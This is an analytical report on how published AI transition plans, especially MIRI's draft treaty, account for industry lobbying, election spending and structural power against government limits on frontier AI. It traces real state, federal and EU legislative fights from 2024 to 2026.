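# How published AI transition plans model industry opposition to state restraint

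## The five plans and the question of government independence

An AI transition plan is a published proposal or forecast about how societies get from today's AI to superintelligence, or avoid getting there. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Five widely read plans are *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human*, *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* and a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Governments play the decisive part in all five.

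Three of the five plans call for restraint, meaning a binding government limit on developing or deploying advanced AI, from a licensing requirement to a ban. Such limits would cost AI developers, chip makers, cloud firms and their investors a lot of money. Industry opposition means these groups' efforts to stop, weaken or delay restraint, and government independence means a government's ability to adopt and enforce a measure they oppose. A plan with a technically sound limit can still fail if no government has that independence.

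### The five texts

The earliest of the three proposals for restraint, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), came from staff of the campaign group ControlAI in October 2024. It sets out a phased plan for policymakers. Countries would first pass laws and set up institutions meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International bodies would then keep those rules from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry, and after that research would turn to powerful AI under human control. The blogger starship006 (2024) appreciated the attempt but judged the plan's safety conditions fairly costly and the measures for meeting them likely to be unpopular.

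MIRI, a research nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from misaligned AI, published its draft treaty in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of the computation used in training) and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so developers could not train another model at that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. The researchers believe the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

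*Keep the Future Human* (March 5, 2025) is a book-length essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. It proposes four measures: public accounting of the computation that AI uses, hard caps on that computation, strict liability (responsibility for harm without proof of fault) for the most dangerous systems, and regulation that tightens as risk increases. Aguirre too says the "key missing ingredient" is political and social will, and he expects it to come, if it comes in time, from people realising what is happening.

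*Situational Awareness* is a strategic essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He launched an AI investment fund alongside it, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He does not want a halt. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will take charge of the race to superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, that the leading laboratories will merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and that Congress will appropriate trillions for chips and power. He regards licensing and safety standards as a category error. He calls his main claim descriptive rather than normative, but this is only partly convincing because the same chapter argues that an earlier start would be better and that no other option is sane.

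The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, from April 2025, is a forecast in the form of a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it as a narrative. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, to two alternative endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". *AI 2027* aims at predictive accuracy and says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". The fair test is therefore whether the government in the story behaves as a real one plausibly would, not whether the story explains how a government ought to beat the industry. The forecast draws partly on tabletop exercises, role-playing sessions that start with an American company in possession of a superhuman coding system. In some sessions, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the governments are "asleep at the wheel, ceding power to the leading company".

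The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since published a prescription, *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026. It describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A reader commenting under the announcement objected that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The same objection applies to the three proposals for restraint, though with different dates.

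### Capture and structural power

A government's independence from industry comes in degrees and varies by policy. A government that can easily fine AI firms for privacy breaches may be unable to cap the computation they use for training. A legally independent regulator does not guarantee independence from industry either. ControlAI proposes independent national AI regulators, and in its brief for the United States it suggests that fees from the regulated firms could fund the agency, as they help to fund the Food and Drug Administration. Such an agency might be less well protected from companies than from politicians.

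Explanations of why regulators come to serve the industries they oversee usually start with *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. It argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The state has the power to coerce, which no firm has. An industry can use that power to keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes or fix prices, and in return it gives political parties votes and resources. Each voter loses too little from any one measure to make learning about it worthwhile, while the firms gain enough to organise. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". The phrase has nevertheless become the common name for regulation that serves the regulated industry rather than the public because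 of the industry's influence.

Stigler wrote mostly about industries that want regulation, whereas the proposals for restraint concern an industry that would lose by it. He briefly discusses licensing rules that would injure a group that can easily act together, and expected such a group to make the rule politically harder to pass and so "weaken, delay, or prevent the legislation". A handful of frontier developers and chip makers can act together very easily. Aguirre treats this concentration as an advantage, as do Scher and colleagues, because enforcers would have only a short supply chain to watch. By Stigler's logic, it also makes opposition easy to organise, and neither effect cancels the other.

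His theory still leaves governments some independence from industry. One of his examples is the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when the railroads wanted to hold back a new competitor. Limits were looser where many farms owned trucks, where rail hauls were long (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railroads seem to have done worse where farmers were an organised interest opposing them. Stigler also thought the political system carries out the "strongly felt preferences of majorities" and filters out only the weak ones.

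Stigler's theory gives a rough way to sort the plans' hopes. It is compatible with a frightened majority forcing the government to act, but much harder to reconcile with good arguments moving officials whose political incentives stay the same. Stigler mocked economists who denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads and trucking, for favouring the railroads. He thought preaching to the commissioners would achieve nothing until someone changed their political support and their rewards.

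An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists the words "as a rule" as the first weakness of Stigler's article because they are far too sweeping. Stigler himself admitted that his statistical results on occupational licensing were not robust.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), set a stricter test, finding capture only where an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly bends regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They call capture strong if the public would do better with no regulation or a complete replacement, and weak if industry influence reduces the benefit but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Weak capture is tolerable in most regulation, since a pollution rule that achieves three quarters of its purpose is still worth having. But a single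 exempted developer could defeat a ban on superintelligence, so weak capture might ruin a plan of this kind even if the law still did some good.

Firms can also get what they want from government without lobbying. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business holds a privileged position in every market economy. Officials answer to voters for jobs and growth, but these depend on private investment, and a government can forbid a firm to do things far more easily than it can order the firm to invest. So officials learn to anticipate what business needs. This kind of influence is called structural power, and firms have it because a government depends on their investment, technology or expertise. Aguirre puts annual investment in advancing AI at hundreds of billions of dollars. Scher and colleagues list costs to industry and financial markets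 among the drawbacks of their proposed treaty, and any finance minister could identify those costs without being lobbied.

Laboratories can also depend on the state. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects that only a state will be able to protect them from foreign spies, which is one reason he thinks they will end up inside a government project.

### Channels of influence

Industry can influence a government in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. Public financing of elections, for example, would not fix an agency's shortage of engineers.

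- Lobbying: firms and their trade groups put arguments, data and draft amendments in front of legislators and officials.
- Election money: donors support candidates who agree with them and spend against those who do not. Stigler expected industries that a representative had refused to work for "a more complaisant successor".
- Supply of expertise: regulators often cannot measure what they regulate without help. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework for frontier AI on this ground. Agreed methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities do not exist, and the framework's remedy is for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to develop them later together with the firms under measurement.
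- Movement of staff: officials take jobs in the industry and industry staff take jobs in government. ProMarket (2021), summarising Stigler's theory, includes later employment among the rewards that an organised industry can offer politicians.
- Threatened loss of investment: a firm warns that it will build its data centres elsewhere, or not at all. This turns Lindblom's silent pressure into a spoken one.
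- Appeals to competition with China: firms argue that a limit at home hands the lead to a rival state. The argument is not empty. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which is why they want a treaty. Aschenbrenner draws on the same rivalry to argue for state control of the laboratories, so the appeal does not always favour the firms.

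### Three questions, and four ways for a law to fail

A plan that says large companies drive the race only begins to describe industry opposition. ControlAI's *Our Campaign* page, for instance, describes an arms race "backed by Big Tech" whose leaders seek the support of nations. That description identifies an adversary but not what the adversary will do when a bill comes up for a vote.

Each of the five plans has at least one step that requires a government to act against industry opposition: signing a treaty, voting on a licensing law, awarding damages in court, or ordering private companies to merge. Some plans describe a cause strong enough to make the government act, such as a disaster or a military threat. Others give no such cause and assume the government will act.

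If the government does not act, some measures might still work in part, because courts, individual states or the firms themselves could carry them out. Others have no value until the last required signature. How much remains also depends on how a measure fails, as a hypothetical law can illustrate.

Suppose a legislature is considering a Frontier Licensing Act, which would require companies to get a licence before training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A new agency could refuse the licence if the company cannot show that the model will stay under control.

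The act is blocked if it never passes. A committee chair declines to schedule it, or a president vetoes it.

A bill can pass but be too weak to restrain AI companies. Its sponsors might raise the compute threshold to 10^28 FLOP to win the last few votes, when no model in training comes near it. Or the agency might keep its staff and title but only have the power to publish an opinion, which the company could ignore and train the model anyway.

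The act is eroded if it passes intact but is weakened afterwards. For example, the agency might grant a waiver in the second year for a project that the defence ministry wants. In the third year, the legislature might cut the agency's budget, and the remaining inspectors might accept the companies' own test results. If a single American state had passed the act, Congress could weaken it at once through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter.

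The licensing act is turned if it stays strict but comes to favour the leading firms. For example, an application might cost $50 million and require two years of safety records, which only three companies have. Those three would get licences and everyone else would be kept out. Stigler thought every politically powerful industry would seek this control over entry, although it can arise without anyone planning it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's observations that large established firms bear the cost of drug trials far better than small innovators do, and that the Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit. Both sets of rules may still do good on balance. Favouring large firms is more of a problem in AI licensing, because the three companies that could get a licence are also the ones closest to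 building superintelligence. Whether the act restrains anything then depends on whether the agency is willing to refuse them.

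## How AI firms and investors have opposed limits since 2024

The real measures of 2024 to 2026 were less demanding than that hypothetical licensing act. Most required developers to write safety plans and report accidents, and the strictest would have forbidden the release of a dangerous model. AI firms and investors still opposed most of them. These measures should be easier to pass than the compute caps or bans in some transition plans, so a government that cannot pass disclosure rules over the industry's objections is unlikely to pass a cap.

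A governor who vetoes a bill after a trade group asks for a veto may have disliked the bill all along, so the veto alone is weak evidence of influence. Stronger evidence would be a participant's account of the pressure, together with changes to the bill in the firms' favor made during that period. New York comes closest to providing both.

### Expert opinion in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States, held in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with Europeans. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of possible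 channels of influence, invited additions and asked which mattered most.

| Channel | What firms do | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frame which risks and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet officials, host events, lobby through trade groups | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research and supply computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select facts about their systems | 9 |
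| Status | Trade on technical and social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

These counts measure how often experts thought a channel important, not how much it changed any law. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. Their main worry was weak regulation or none. Only three discussed firms using rules to keep out competitors, and one thought such barriers irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is some evidence against the fear that firms will turn strict rules to their own advantage, at least at that stage.

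According to the interviews, companies regularly tell policymakers that regulation would make America lose an AI race with China. They also present safety and innovation as opposites, or argue that rules on open-source models would hurt economic growth. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 news articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They identified 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of corporate capture. The most common patterns were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing law. Journalists write about conspicuous conduct, so quiet lobbying is probably underrepresented in that sample. Neither study shows whether a particular bill would have passed if the firms had stayed silent.

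### California: a veto, then a weaker law

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to write protocols against catastrophes, submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable for harm. The state assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9, but several organisations, including the Chamber of Commerce, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

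Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill sorted models by cost and size instead of actual risk, so it would impose strict rules on large models even for basic tasks but miss small, dangerous ones.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 overlap only partly with the industry's. The state's Chamber of Commerce, CalChamber (2024), thanked him and argued that the bill would have stifled innovation, a concern Newsom also mentioned. But his worry about small models suggests a broader law than SB 1047, which the Chamber did not want. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Early in his letter, he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He may have written that because he felt those companies' structural power, or he may just have been describing his state.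 The industry got the outcome it wanted, and its influence on the decision is plausible but unproven.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same senator. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, but the signing was not a clear defeat for the industry. Late amendments had cut the fines, narrowed whistleblower protections, relaxed the reporting duties and removed third-party audits, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2026). Under one amendment, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it learned in training) only if the theft leads to death or injury.

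Lobbyists had told Wiener that they disliked the early drafts, but outsiders cannot trace specific edits to specific companies. Wiener did not answer a request for his correspondence with industry, and legislative officials declined to release it, citing an exemption in California's open-records law. Even Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, spent $200,000 lobbying on it. The bill became law despite opposition from firms that wanted no law, but it was much weaker than the draft.

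### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, had written a stricter bill than California's SB 53. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a law like SB 53 and opened negotiations with a nearly identical text. She signed the RAISE Act on December 19 only after legislative leaders had agreed to rewrite it. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

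| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | By the computing cost of their models | By revenue, above $500 million |
| Unsafe models | Ban on release | Warning in the safety plan |
| Theft of weights | Report unconditionally | Report if it causes death or injury |
| First violation | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million |
| Repeat violation | Up to $30 million | Up to $3 million |

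The sponsors won some things back. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and must explain in detail how they handle risks. A new state office has broader authority than its Californian counterpart. Gounardes called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. The San Francisco Public Press objected that the new definition of a critical incident generally covers only events that have already hurt someone. This objection seems right, because a short reporting deadline does little to prevent a disaster if it only starts after the disaster has happened.

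The industry combined advertising, election spending and fundraising. In the weeks before Hochul's deadline, the American Innovators Network, a group supported by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent over $100,000 on digital ads and sent New Yorkers many text messages. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), targeted Bores, who was running for Congress. Hochul also raised money in San Francisco with help from the president of Tech:NYC, an industry group that had lobbied against the bill, and from Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future. On the other side, Bores had co-hosted a fundraiser that brought Hochul's campaign nearly $250,000.

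Gounardes said that he and his colleagues "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations, and that the governor's office insisted on California's approach. His account may be self-serving, since a legislator who accepts a poor compromise has reason to blame lobbyists. Hochul's explanation was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Governors can also have ordinary reasons to match California's rules. Tech:NYC (2025) praised the alignment for sparing companies a patchwork of laws.

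Still, the evidence of industry influence is stronger here than in the SB 1047 veto. A sponsor of the act describes the pressure, and the governor opened negotiations by replacing most of his text with California language that the industry had already helped to soften. This happened even though polls put support for the act at 84 percent and 73 of the 79 letters to legislators backed it. That fits Stigler's view that politics filters out preferences that are widespread but not strongly felt.

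The legislature loosened the act after Hochul signed it, but she had made those changes a condition of signing, so the act is better described as weakened than eroded. There is little sign that the leading firms used it against competitors, because its revenue threshold exempts smaller developers.

### The attempts to stop states from legislating

Companies facing AI rules in many states would rather persuade Congress to forbid those rules than fight them state by state. A vice president of the trade group NetChoice called for explicit federal preemption and one national standard in Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026). The first attempt at preemption, in 2025, was a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. According to Lima-Strong's *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI* (2025), supporters later cut the moratorium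 to five years and limited it to states seeking federal broadband grants. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise then tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, but conceded defeat in December. According to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, the opponents included child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Steve Bannon on the right and Bernie Sanders on the left. Like the truck-owning farmers in Stigler's example, some opponents were already organised and had their own interests at stake. Many senators worried about child safety and copyright. A coalition that defends a state's right to protect children online might not unite behind a cap on training.

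President Trump endorsed preemption shortly after a White House visit by Nathan Leamer, who runs a group financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The visit shows the industry had access, but it does not prove that Leamer changed the president's mind. The administration had its own argument about competition with China.

After Congress refused, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot block states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after the order. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported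 that several of the order's follow-up steps, including the Commerce Department's review of state laws, were still stalled in May 2026.

The next attempt came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years in exchange for federal duties on large frontier developers. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) records that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO union federation and consumer groups criticised the preemption. The sponsors then split up the draft, and the part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The July version would have barred new state obligations on developers for risk transparency,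 audits and incident reporting.

On November 19, two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan proposed that more protective state laws should survive. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it is unclear whether the industry would still want the bill, since a federal minimum could leave companies with the same patchwork of state laws as before. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, estimates from its own assumptions that full preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Its argument that the government would forgo revenue by letting states regulate is an appeal to structural power.

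The 99 to 1 vote was a defeat for the industry, but it supports the transition plans less than the margin suggests, because the firms needed a majority of Congress to pass something new. To stop SB 1047, opponents needed only a governor's veto. With a licensing law or a treaty, the supporters of restraint would again be the ones who had to win votes.

### Illinois, Connecticut, Colorado and Utah

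Some states passed AI laws despite this opposition. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and that Trahan's office counts Illinois with California and New York among the states whose frontier safety laws the federal bill would take over. The signing was a defeat for anyone who wanted no state rules, but it reveals little about how strict the law is, since companies in California and New York had obtained much of what they wanted before the final text. Opposition failed more clearly in Connecticut, where Governor Ned Lamont signed the state's broad AI law, SB 5, after CCIA had objected to it at a hearing in March 2026 and asked for a veto in May.

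Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and that the legislature replaced the act before any judge had ruled. It also reports a complaint from EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, that the replacement, which relies on notices, removed many important safety and testing requirements. The measure was eroded, since the state adopted it and then loosened it. The lawsuits probably contributed, though it is hard to separate xAI's share from the federal government's, and Colorado may have had its own reasons to want a simpler law.

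Utah's HB 286 would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This should not count as proof of corporate influence, because the administration may have been doing what AI companies wanted or may have agreed with them independently. Either way, a transition plan that depends on the federal government has a problem. The bill's author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, later unseated a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the primary vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

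### The European Union's postponement

The EU's AI Act sets duties, including risk management and human oversight, for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also added restrictions, banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

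Technology companies had pressed the EU to simplify its digital rules. Birhane and colleagues note that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, went from calling for "simplification" to explicitly advocating deregulation in October 2025. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that senior members of the Commission held 77 percent of their registered meetings on AI in 2023 with industry. Another described attempts to weaken the draft AI Act through a wide exemption for open-source models and a higher compute threshold for advanced ones.

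That is a motive and an opportunity, but the Commission also had another reason for delay, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. One interviewee suspected some companies of deliberately slowing down the standards bodies, but nobody else in the study raised this. Whatever the cause, the duties were postponed by between 12 and 16 months before they ever applied. They govern uses of AI rather than the training of frontier models, so the postponement is only indirect evidence about a ban on superintelligence, but it does show that a law can be weakened after it passes.

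### Election spending in 2025 and 2026

Experts in only four of the 17 interviews in early 2024 named donations as an important channel, although one other expert correctly expected them to become important. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and, by its own account, raised $125 million by the end of the year. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that its largest named donors were Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together, and Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. The group was modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which rewards friendly candidates in both parties and punishes hostile ones.

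Public First Action, which supports stricter AI rules, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Meta put $65 million into two super PACs of its own, mostly to support pro-technology candidates in California.

Leading the Future concentrated on primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. It claimed early wins in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. In Texas it spent $1.4 million on four Republicans, all of whom won or reached a runoff, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its best-known success came in June 2026, when Bores lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan after it had spent $8 million against him.

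Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his loss. He may be partly right, but Public First spent $15 million on his behalf, nearly twice as much as the other side, so spending alone does not easily explain the result. The winning side also lost support after the race. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and in October Conway distanced himself from the group that had opposed Bores.

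NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million over the whole election and that 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won in November, with two races still undecided. It also reports that Public First spent over $63 million by its own count and that 10 of its 17 candidates won. The success rates, 85 and 59 percent, are not comparable because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report summarised in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The network spent over $4 million on the campaign of one of them, the Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina.

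The super PAC spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. It may have had a bigger effect that election results don't show, if legislators saw what happened to Bores and decided not to write a bill, though such deterrence is very hard to measure. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thought that members of Congress would be more frightened of voters than of the spending.

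*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers, with a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 percent called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. This is good news for supporters of regulation, but AI was one issue among many in a national swing. Much of the anger was also about data centres and electricity bills, and a voter who objects to a local data centre does not necessarily support a compute cap.

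Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that even with the new majority, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that gets them. His group can therefore block a bill if 41 senators are reluctant to support it, even if the group doesn't win most elections.

### Political spending and the commercial stake

All these sums are small next to the business they are meant to protect. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Leading the Future's spending comes to

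$54 million ÷ $725,000 million ≈ 0.0074 percent,

or about one dollar in 13,400. At $725 billion a year, the four companies invest roughly $83 million an hour, so the super PAC's whole campaign cost about as much as 39 minutes of their investment.

On a broader count, Andreessen and Horowitz gave a total of $116 million during the election cycle and the Brockmans gave $50 million (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Adding Meta's $65 million brings the total to $231 million, which is still only 0.03 percent of the planned investment, and some of that money had nothing to do with AI policy.

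The comparison is imperfect because only Meta, of the four companies, is among these donors, and because a law would destroy less than the full amount of capital spending. Companies could cancel some projects, and a cap on training would leave many ordinary cloud services alone. But if a law put only one percent of a single year's investment at risk, that would still be $7.25 billion, or 134 times what Leading the Future spent.

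The industry's mixed results in 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if Congress came close to passing a compute cap. More spending might bring more backlash, as it did after the Bores race, but the firms would not be short of money. Ten times Leading the Future's spending would still be less than the four companies plan to invest in seven hours.

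## MIRI's treaty: leaders who understand the danger overrule industry

MIRI's draft agreement would put far more than one percent of the industry's investment at risk. It would bar developers from training new frontier models and could bar chip designers from making faster chips.

Scher and colleagues expect governments to overrule the firms once leaders understand the danger. If presidents and ministers believe that superintelligence could kill everyone no matter who builds it, they will want to stop it. The United States and China then agree to a halt that neither would accept alone, and each government makes its own companies comply. The plan depends almost entirely on convincing leaders of the danger, because a government that truly fears extinction would presumably not yield to industry objections.

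### What the agreement would ban

The limits cover training runs and the chips developers need for them. The draft's unit for counting chips is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia processor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Other training above 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring, after American and Chinese inspectors on site both approve |
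| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at a declared, monitored site |

The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an unmonitored cluster of the legal size is little use for breaking the ban. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could break it in under three hours, so the draft requires continuous verification at every declared site.

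The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, far below the frontier. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above that level by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) counts about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Even a new model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute would break the ban. MIRI's limit is a hundredth of the 10^26 operations at which the FRONTIER Act's duties start, and a thousandth of Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP.

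Scher and colleagues chose such a low number because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms keep making smaller runs more powerful. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. A limit on compute alone would therefore become less effective over time, so the agreement also restricts research into more efficient training.

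The treaty would hurt chip designers more than AI developers. A developer could keep its chips and go on selling its existing models, but could not replace those models with anything much better. The draft would restrict research on designing more powerful or more efficient AI chips and on better ways of making them, and a new technical body would decide whether to monitor or ban this work. The treaty's council could also cap the number of AI chips that factories produce each year, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement.

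### From understanding to a treaty

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. But they argue that the will to act would exist if people, including world leaders, understood the risks. They think even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough, since governments already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely, for example in nuclear power.

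The 2026 summary lists two other things that could move governments: an alarming crisis or near miss, and a groundswell of popular support. MIRI also points out that states have often lacked the will for a policy until suddenly they had it. That is true of policies that eventually passed, but many others never found any support, and the observation does not help predict which group the treaty will fall into.

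An appendix sketches a path in six stages, which the researchers offer as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. In the first stage, the two heads of state promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries start to track chips. In the second, the governments set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of major training runs. They negotiate the training ban and test ways to verify it only in the third stage. The agreement takes effect in the fourth. In the fifth, the world works on the problems that block safe superintelligence, such as alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), and in the sixth it builds superintelligence safely.

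The early stages would require little of companies beyond some paperwork, so industry opposition should be mild at first and grow sharply when governments consider a training ban. A successful summit and a working hotline would therefore be only weak evidence that the two governments could complete the third stage.

### Where companies appear in the plan

Scher and colleagues concede that "significant political obstacles" stand in the way, but they don't say who would create them. The agreement, their July 2026 conference version and MIRI's summary don't discuss lobbying, election money or any other way firms might keep a government from signing. MIRI's staff may have discussed these elsewhere.

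Companies in the plan mostly comply. In the appendix on finding chips, AI companies that expect the agreement install security measures before it starts, so that inspectors only have to check them. Owners who hand over small clusters might get compensation or cheap electricity. For the United States, the draft suggests using eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays the owner.

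Compensation is a sensible idea and the closest the plan comes to a strategy for reducing opposition, but it would be expensive. Even if Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta kept their data centres, much of their planned $725 billion in spending makes sense only if AI keeps improving. The draft offers to pay for chips but not for lost growth. Congress would also have to approve the money, which gives opponents another chance to block it.

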